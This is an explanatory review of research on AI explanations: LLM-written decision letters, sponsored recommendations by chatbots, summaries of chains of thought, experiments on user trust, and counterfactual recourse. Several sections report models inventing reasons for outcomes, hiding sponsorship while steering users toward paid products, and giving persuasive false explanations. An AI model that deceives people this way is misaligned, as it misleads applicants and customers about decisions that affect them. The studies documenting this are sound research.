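| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
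| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Another AI model extracted these claims from the letters. The researchers checked 100 letters by hand and found the extraction fully correct in 94, so small differences in the table may mean little. The gap between the largest and smallest models is much too wide to be due to extraction errors.

Most mistakes about direction made the letters more believable. In 86% of these mistakes, the letter presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German loan data, for instance, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described either factor correctly. An applicant told that a critical credit history had helped might reasonably doubt the whole system, but GPT-4o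 mini's version would give them no reason to.

Models also invented problems when all three factors had helped. Two models wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts instead, writing to employees with outside job offers that they had received few. Given a bad outcome, the language model wrote a letter that made the outcome seem to follow from the person's record.

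These mistakes affected women more than men. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model described the direction of the most important factor correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's gender from the model would not prevent this gap, because the error depended on their experience.

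Giving the language model applicants' personal characteristics caused other problems. The system that made the law school decisions did not receive applicants' race, but the researchers sometimes included it in the language model's prompt. When they did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that "your gender and race played no role in this decision" for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. That statement is stronger than the evidence, since other factors can carry information about race even if the system never receives it. The disclaimers also took up space in letters of at most 250 words, and the letters that included them covered fewer of the factors outside the top three.

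A letter that matches the scores perfectly can still misdescribe the decision if the scores are wrong. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, calculated SHAP and LIME scores for a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. The two methods largely agreed on which ten factors mattered most but not on their order. The reason a letter presents as most important may therefore depend on which method the lender chose.

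They then had a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, write explanations from the four highest-ranked factors. They prompted it to avoid jargon and numerals and always took its most likely wording, which are common precautions against invented content. In the case they audited, the explanation still described three factors as raising the risk when their scores showed they had lowered it. One case from a small model can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the larger study's results for small models and shows that careful prompting doesn't guarantee an accurate letter.

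Pratama and Tseng conclude that lenders need to check the text after the model has written it, and Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend a verification step. Checking this text is easier than testing a self-explanation, because it can be compared with the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that makes this comparison. One component extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. Another then supplies the correct figures for a revision.

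Such a check has to cover whether the text describes each factor correctly, not just which factors it mentions. In tests of *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, the written explanations mentioned factors that made up 94% of total SHAP weight. That is good coverage, but an explanation could score just as high while being wrong about whether every factor raised or lowered the prediction.

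### Explaining a recommendation

A shopping assistant can work in a similar way. One system ranks the products, and a language model receives the top few, their descriptions and the customer's request, then writes a recommendation. The ranking may depend on what similar customers bought, on the company's profit margin or on a payment from the seller. If the language model isn't given any of this information, it can only base its reasons on the descriptions and the request. "These headphones are light and have a long battery life" may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why the headphones were ranked first.

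Even when a language model's instructions mention a payment, its answer may not. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. They told the models to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but let them choose which flight to recommend. When a user asked for a recommendation, the options were a sponsored flight and another that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

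In another test, the user asked to book a specific flight that was not sponsored, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, which Wu and colleagues say could break US rules on deceptive advertising. The researchers found no false statements about the price, duration or stops of either flight, so a user who checked these details would have found no errors but still not known why the model brought up the alternative.

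A model that favours sponsors less may still be less open about them. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsored flights less often than the other leading models, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, which recommended sponsored flights most often, failed to disclose the sponsorship less than 40% of the time.

The customer's apparent wealth also influenced the recommendations. Models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose requests suggested they were well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poorer. This may be kinder than treating everyone alike, but a wealthy customer would probably want to know that the assistant had considered their wealth.

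A model's arguments can make sponsored recommendations very effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Because the selection was random, a sponsored book's qualities could not explain why the chatbot promoted it, even if the book suited the reader.

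| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose one. Only 22.3% of people in the unlabelled persuasion group noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. With the warning and labels, the share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A label discloses the payment but doesn't remove the chatbot's arguments for the book.

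Customers may be able to protect themselves simply by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested this by repeating the flight experiment with twelve models. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average for ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero for two OpenAI models. The table puts the prices side by side, so the user doesn't have to rely on the assistant's reasons, though it doesn't reveal the sponsorship.

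Maier and colleagues also found that three unnoticed errors in their own software had each shifted a result by tens of percentage points, so the exact rates in such experiments deserve caution. Instructions from the company may be less dependable than the table. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than it did without that instruction.

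These experiments are becoming more relevant as chatbot providers turn to advertising. OpenAI has started to include advertisements in ChatGPT, and travel and shopping sites already use assistants that recommend products on their own platforms. Salvi and colleagues note that major AI companies are experimenting with sponsored content, even though chat advertising was once described as a "last resort". The results show that a company could influence recommendations with a few lines of instructions that the customer never sees. They don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves.

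### Summarising a hidden chain of thought

A reasoning summary is a much shorter version of the full chain of thought, often written by a different model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries shown for Claude models are only about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes such summaries.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that the summaries of the models' reasoning were often empty. The researchers assessed only the final answers, because they considered the summaries too compressed and possibly too unfaithful to score.

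A summary can omit an important step, make a passing thought look decisive or make a tentative argument sound certain. Even an accurate summary can mislead if the chain of thought left out what influenced the decision, as Gemma's did with the tone of the loan application.

There is little evidence on how often summaries leave out something important. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trained a model to summarise its own reasoning step by step. Two people checked 20 of these summaries and found one that missed critical information. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. The result may also not apply to commercial summaries, because many companies use a separate model to write them.

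The length of a summary is a poor guide to how much of the explanation it preserves. A summary of a long calculation can drop most of the arithmetic without harming the reader's understanding. But a remark about an applicant's religion might be one sentence in several pages, and a summariser that ranks importance by length or repetition would probably cut it. The summariser has only the text to work from, so it can't identify which sentence changed the decision.

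Companies could measure this because they have both the hidden reasoning and the summary. They could plant hints in questions, as Young did, and count how often a hint acknowledged in the chain of thought also appears in the summary. If models acknowledged about 70% of the hints they followed, as in Young's tests, and a summariser kept 90% of those acknowledgments, users would learn about roughly 63% of the hints the models followed. About 30% would be missing from the chain of thought itself, and the summariser would drop about another 7%.

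## What explanations do to lay users' trust and judgement

A user who is given a model's reasons has to decide how far to believe them. Researchers have often tested explanations by asking people afterwards how much they trust or understand the system. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that these ratings don't always predict how well people decide. An explanation can make people more confident without improving their judgement, and they may judge better with one they find unhelpful.

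### What the studies measure

Readers may like an explanation, or say it makes them trust the system. They may accept more of the system's correct answers, or more of its wrong ones. They may get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is what protects them from bad decisions.

People's stated trust in a system can differ from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study that measures both how much people say they rely on a system and how often they use its predictions. The paper notes that people may also follow a system by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

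A rise in trust is not a benefit in itself. Suppose readers judge 100 answers, and an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If 50 of the answers are right, the readers accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones, so they judge no better overall. If 90 are right, they accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one, a net gain of eight. If only 30 are right, they make four more mistakes than before. If p is the share of answers that are right,

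Change in correct judgements = p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

Even where readers benefit from explanations, they learn nothing about which answers to doubt. A banner telling them to trust the system could have the same effect, and anyone who accepts a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected is worse off.

People will also trust a system without good reason. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) told people that an intelligent algorithm called the "E-meter" was interpreting the feelings in their writing. It responded at random, but people readily trusted it, even though they knew their own feelings better than any program could.

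Most experiments on this subject use exam problems or factual questions, because researchers need to know the right answer to count mistakes. A loan refusal has no right answer to check against, and an applicant can't overturn it by disagreeing with it. The experiments therefore show whether readers notice errors, but not whether they would consider a decision fair.

### Reasons that contain no information

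An empty reason can still persuade people. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though everyone at the machine has to make copies. It didn't for a larger request. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises their interpretation that people think carefully about a reason only when something prompts them to. They notice when a reason is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one.

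In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a program that recommended meals, and found that these could earn about as much trust as real ones. Sarkar also warns that users can trust meaningless explanations, and considers it a "dark pattern" (a design that misleads users) to present a model's after-the-fact account as a real explanation.

"Your profile was not a strong match" is an explanation of this kind. If Langer and her colleagues were right, people may accept it without thinking when it comes with an unwanted film recommendation, but they have more reason to notice that it is empty when it comes with a mortgage refusal.

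Explanations with real content can also make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as Bansal and colleagues found in 2021. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. Participants relied more on the system's predictions when they saw explanations, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. On average, their decisions were no more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made participants take longer to decide, and fewer of those who read them were more accurate than the AI system.

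### An experiment on false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited people online who were not experts in the subjects tested, and randomly assigned about 25 to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a set based on India's engineering entrance exams, along with an AI model's answer to each. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

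One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation, which was the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. These four groups also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | Said it helped them understand |
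|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | not asked |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right from wrong. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and people who read it judged as accurately as those who read the two-sided arguments. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered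 acceptance of wrong ones, though by less than the two-sided arguments did.

Few of the differences are statistically reliable. After allowing for variation between people and problems, the two-sided group judged more accurately than the group that saw only answers, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with one-sided arguments as with two-sided ones. The two-sided group did not differ reliably from the chain-of-thought or summary groups on either measure. Two-sided arguments look like the safest of these options, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the only useful one. Even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

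More troublingly, readers said in 83% of cases that the one-sided arguments showed how the first model had reached its answer. The arguments could not show this, because a model wrote them after being given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. The chain of thought, which the first model had at least written before answering, got the lowest score. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which ones helped them understand the model would have picked the type that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

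Readers who found a chain of thought helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful chains of thought were wrong, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that confusing people improves their judgement. A muddled chain of thought may have been a useful warning. If so, a company that tidies the text before showing it to users may remove that warning.

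The two-sided arguments were not faithful explanations either. In one problem, the model gave the correct value of an integral. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong and choosing option B, but included no claim that the model had made them. The experiment somewhat supports Sarkar's proposal to show users such arguments as an aid to judgement, but a rejected applicant can't learn from them what led to the rejection.

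### Format, length, timing and confidence

The format of a model's reasoning can affect whether people find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people recruited in university classes. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats, and used only problems that it solved correctly in all six. They put one error into some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to find it.

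| Format | Preferred overall | Reported an error in a sound text | Found the real error | How easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Several attempts, with the majority's reasoning shown | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
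| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

More people preferred plans than any other format, but readers of plans missed over 40% of the errors and often reported errors that weren't there. Readers of plain step-by-step reasoning found nearly all the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that best help them check for errors.

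However, the plan beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11, so the preference for it is weak. Participants also had some grounds for choosing the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, since they found 90.5% of the errors in it, although they also raised the most false alarms with it. Each person checked only one problem in each format, so if about half of those texts contained errors, the gap between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates is roughly three people.

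Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. Headings and numbered parts made it easier to see where the reasoning changed direction, but not which parts mattered. Format made little difference in another small study, *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which had 18 graduate students read the combined reasoning of four models as a graph, a vote or a debate, then answer questions about it. They got between 79% and 82% right in each format.

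Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that users who read models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations made users more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A company that adds detail to seem more transparent may therefore lead users to trust its system more than its accuracy warrants.

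Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether the timing of a model's displayed reasoning matters. They gave 68 people a series of factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, together with a model's answer and reasoning. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click a button to see it. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Some participants said they would like to see a summary first and open the full reasoning if needed.

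A single sentence about confidence had a clearer effect. When the reasoning ended with a statement such as "I am confident in my reasoning", people accepted 96% of the answers, compared with 91% when it had no such statement and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. Participants treated these sentences as evidence, even though the researchers had assigned them and they carried no information about whether an answer was right.

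Accurate confidence statements can help users. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users estimated the model's accuracy better and got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A confidence statement can therefore inform or mislead users, depending on whether a company has checked it against the model's actual record.

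Sun and colleagues also tested flawed reasoning. In the Miami example, the model answered correctly that the city is not on the West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning began by placing Miami in California. Acceptance fell from 94% with sound reasoning to 86% with flawed reasoning. People who already know where Miami is should accept the answer despite the bad argument for it, so the high acceptance isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Because the answers appear to have been correct throughout, the result doesn't show whether flawed reasoning would help people catch a wrong one. Several participants did say that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them more wary.

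### Spotting a false reason

Detecting a wrong answer is different from detecting an unfaithful explanation. A model can give the right answer with an explanation that misdescribes how it got there, and a reader who checks the answer will find nothing wrong. A model can also give a wrong answer with an explanation that accurately describes its bad reasoning, which may help the reader catch the mistake. Most of the experiments on trust test only whether people detect wrong answers or faulty steps.

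*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether people notice false reasons. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. The assistant justified its suggestions in several ways, including with explanations that the researchers had told it to make false. When participants rated the responses one at a time, they found those with false explanations about as sensible, useful and trustworthy as the others. When they ranked responses side by side, they trusted the ones with false explanations less.

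This suggests that people need something to compare an explanation with. An applicant refused a loan usually gets only one explanation, like the participants who noticed nothing. The ranking result may also be less encouraging than it looks. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the other explanations were accurate, so participants may have marked down the false ones because they sounded odd. People might accept a false explanation that sounds normal even when they can compare it with others.

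Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a chain of thought influenced what came later. They took two open models' reasoning on simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If that sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people the original reasoning and asked them to pick the one influential sentence from four options.

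When people were asked which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one, they chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the more obvious choice, an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the length in the question.

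All the participants had degrees, spoke English as their first language, and could earn extra money for a high score. Neither more education nor experience with AI made them more accurate. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Ordinary readers of a chain of thought are unlikely to do better.

The test was also strange, because people don't normally ask which sentence prompted the next. A reader could fail it and still correctly understand that the model multiplied three sprints by three days by 60 metres. The result therefore shows that people can't work out what influenced a model by reading its text as they would read a person's, but not that they misunderstand everything in a chain of thought. An applicant looking for the real reason for a rejection would have to make a similar inference about what influenced the model.

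*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations about news headlines can even be more convincing than true ones. Deceptive explanations also strengthened belief in false headlines more than wrong verdicts without explanation did. People were less convinced when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, so readers can do some checking. But checking the logic doesn't help with a reason like Gemma's objection to the vacation loan, which was sensible in itself.

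Readers can catch some false statements by comparing them with what they know. An employee with several outside job offers would notice the error in a letter claiming they had few. Omissions from an explanation are much harder to notice. For example, most people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered towards unlabelled sponsored books did not notice any bias.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve people's decisions, and the clearest example comes from Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

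| What participants saw with the answer | Own answers correct | Agreed when the model was right | Chose the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who read the model's explanations did much better than any other group. They also did better than the model, which would have scored 60%, so they can't just have copied its answers. The improvement in accuracy is statistically strong, although each group had only 20 people. The evidence on correcting errors is less certain, because the paper reports the same test result for error correction as for accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

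In the first test by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made people more confident in their answers to visual puzzles, but no more accurate. The 27 participants had to work out which shape completed a pattern. They answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

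In a larger experiment with 100 people, those who worked alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. When the system was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. This looks like strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. An earlier version of the paper called the overall pattern a "persuasion paradox" and concluded that explanations can strengthen confidence and reliance without improving people's performance, and can sometimes make it worse.

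The revised versions of August and November 2026 are more cautious, reporting that the differences in error correction among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, gaps this large would still appear in about 5.5% of such experiments, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result isn't good evidence that explanations cause harm, but it doesn't show that they are harmless either, because an experiment with 20 people in each group and only four wrong answers per person could have missed a real effect. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

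The earlier version suggests why explanations helped with the LSAT but not with the puzzles. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a written explanation can break it into steps that readers can check. Readers have to turn a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes before they can use it. This is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it directly. They also used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain the puzzles, so those explanations may have been worse.

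A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), also found a benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. Greater confidence is appropriate when accuracy also rises, but a study this small is weak evidence about other tasks.

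Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people who know little about the subject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which no type of explanation helped such people much. In the experiment on false trust, however, explanations seemed to help. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged the model's answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation, 51.2% with one-sided arguments, and between 56.7% and 58.9% with a chain of thought, a summary or two-sided arguments. Those who already knew how to solve a problem did best with the answer alone, judging 80% of answers correctly. These subgroups are small, and 46.7% is worse than guessing, so part of the apparent gain may be due to chance.

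Readers' ability to check an answer may matter more than how much they know. Lim and colleagues cite research that found that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people bother to verify it only when doing so takes little effort. An LSAT question meets both conditions, because everything needed to check the reasoning is on the page. Hong and Roth's volunteers also did best when an explanation included a criterion they could apply themselves.

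Most decisions about people meet these conditions only in part. An applicant told that a missed payment counted against them can use their bank statements to check whether they missed one, but not whether it affected the model's decision at all, or affected it more than their income did.

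## Explanations that tell people what to change

An applicant who gets a list of factors can't work out how much each one counted. A lender can be more specific by naming a change that would have led to approval, such as "If you had owed $2,000 less, we would have approved your loan." Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by running the application again with the lower debt. The explanation also gives the applicant a goal.

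People can seek recourse by contesting a decision or by changing their situation, but computer scientists usually study only the second. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering factors within their control, while the model stays the same.

### Searching for the smallest change

Many methods for finding such changes build on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Its method starts from x, the applicant's real details, and looks for x′, a changed version that gets the desired result y′ while staying as close as possible to x. To find it, a program minimises

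λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's result for the changed version, and the first part measures how far that result is from the target. The distance d measures how much the applicant's details have changed. The weight λ sets how much the first part counts relative to d, and the program raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to the target.

An invented lender shows how this works. With all amounts in thousands of dollars, its model calculates

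score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

and approves anyone who scores at least 36. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 60 − 30 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. Raising the income to 33 would bring the score to 66 − 30 = 36. Cutting the debt to 8 would do the same, since 60 − 24 = 36.

If d simply adds up the changes, cutting the debt by 2 is a smaller change than raising the income by 3. But with λ set to 1, the program returns a cut of only $1,944, because the last $56 would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. The score would be 35.83, and the lender would still refuse. With λ set to 10, the cut is $1,994 and the score is 35.98. Increasing λ further brings the cut as close to $2,000 as needed.

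The answer also depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by a measure of how much that factor typically varies between people. If this figure is 12 for income and 4 for debt, the raise has a distance of 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 and the debt cut 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the raise is now nearer. Squaring the original changes before adding them gives a third answer, which is to earn $923 more and owe $1,385 less. All three answers are true of the model. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add the changes without squaring them because the resulting explanation tends to change only one or two factors, which makes it easier to follow.

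A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, one student needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, and another needed to lower one of 3.7 to −1.6. When the researchers adjusted for how much each factor varies, the exam scores changed instead of the grade averages. For the two Black students in the example, race changed as well. One of them would have got an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.

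An explanation that names the wrong factor can harm someone who acts on it. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant that they have not been in their job long enough, although its score does not depend on time in a job. The applicant waits a year and reapplies with the same income and debt. The score is still 30, and the lender refuses again. To stay in their current job, the applicant may even have turned down one paying $33,000 that would have got them the loan. The search method avoids this mistake because it tests each change on the model before recommending it.

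### Changes a person can make

Nobody can follow advice to change their race. Ustun and colleagues therefore search only among changes that are possible. Age and marital status stay fixed, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and nobody can go from five credit cards to half a card. Among the possible changes, the program picks the one with the lowest cost:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

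In this formula, a is the set of changes, A(x) contains the changes open to this person, and +1 stands for approval. One of the cost measures they propose compares people by rank. A cost of 0.25 means any successful plan has to move the person at least 25 percentiles on some factor, such as from the 50th to the 75th percentile of income.

The method works for models that add up weighted factors, such as the invented lender's. For these models it can also prove when no possible change would succeed, so a lender could check for this before using the model. Ustun and colleagues tested models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. A routine setting that makes a model use fewer factors barely affected accuracy but nearly doubled the median difficulty of the changes needed for approval, from 0.20 to 0.39. Some customers could do nothing to win approval because the model considered whether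 they had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers suggest considering only recent defaults instead.

Recourse can also depend on whose data the lender used. In a second test, researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35. Each model approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. A young person refused by the second model could get an accurate explanation of what to change and still have little hope of making the change.

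An explanation can suggest a change that is possible but not sensible. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues produced from German loan data included no longer having a co-applicant (someone who applies for the loan jointly). Another of their lists, for a 28-year-old, included being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. The models had presumably picked up odd patterns in their data, and the search for changes found them. Few lenders would want to send applicants such advice, but leaving it out would hide evidence that something is wrong with the model.

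Advice should also be causally coherent, which means accounting for how one change causes others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. Considering each figure alone, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches $225,000. Advising the applicant to reach a salary of $100,000 would therefore ask for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

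Advice that ignores how one change causes another can fail, or demand more than necessary. Suppose the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 finds a job that pays 33, but has to borrow 2 for a car to commute. The score is 66 − 36 = 30, the same as before. If the applicant instead gets a raise of $1,200 and puts it all toward debt, the score is 62.4 − 26.4 = 36 (ignoring tax). Telling this person to earn $3,000 more is accurate only if nothing else changes.

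Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest set of details, and working out everything the action would affect before checking whether the decision changes. They prove that in general the simpler method guarantees success only when the factors a person changes don't affect any others. Their method requires knowing how the factors affect one another, and a lender seldom has reliable information about that.

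Wachter and colleagues had already explained that they left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because people checking their records for mistakes don't need them. If the lender has recorded the wrong debt, for example, correcting the figure won't change the applicant's income. Both positions seem right for different uses. An explanation can treat the factors as independent when it helps someone find an error, but not when it tells them what to change over the next year.

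### When language models suggest the changes

These methods run the decision model many times or calculate directly from its weights. When an applicant asks a language model what would have changed its decision, it can answer at once, but it may not have tested the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measured whether such answers are valid and minimal. An answer is valid if the model decides differently when given the changed details in a new session, and minimal if no smaller change would have changed the decision.

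The researchers built three small, artificial sets of cases so they could get the model's decision in every possible case and find the smallest change that would reverse it. In one, the model predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The set had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the researchers got a prediction for each of the 1,920 combinations. The other two sets were about house prices and heart disease, with four factors each. The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, asking first for any change that would reverse the prediction and then for the smallest one.

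When the models got the simple request, their suggestions nearly always worked but changed much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but on average it overshot the smallest successful change by 16% of the full range of cases on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, it described the largest house the researchers allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

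When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The suggestions that worked were close to the smallest possible change, but the models rarely found that exact change.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
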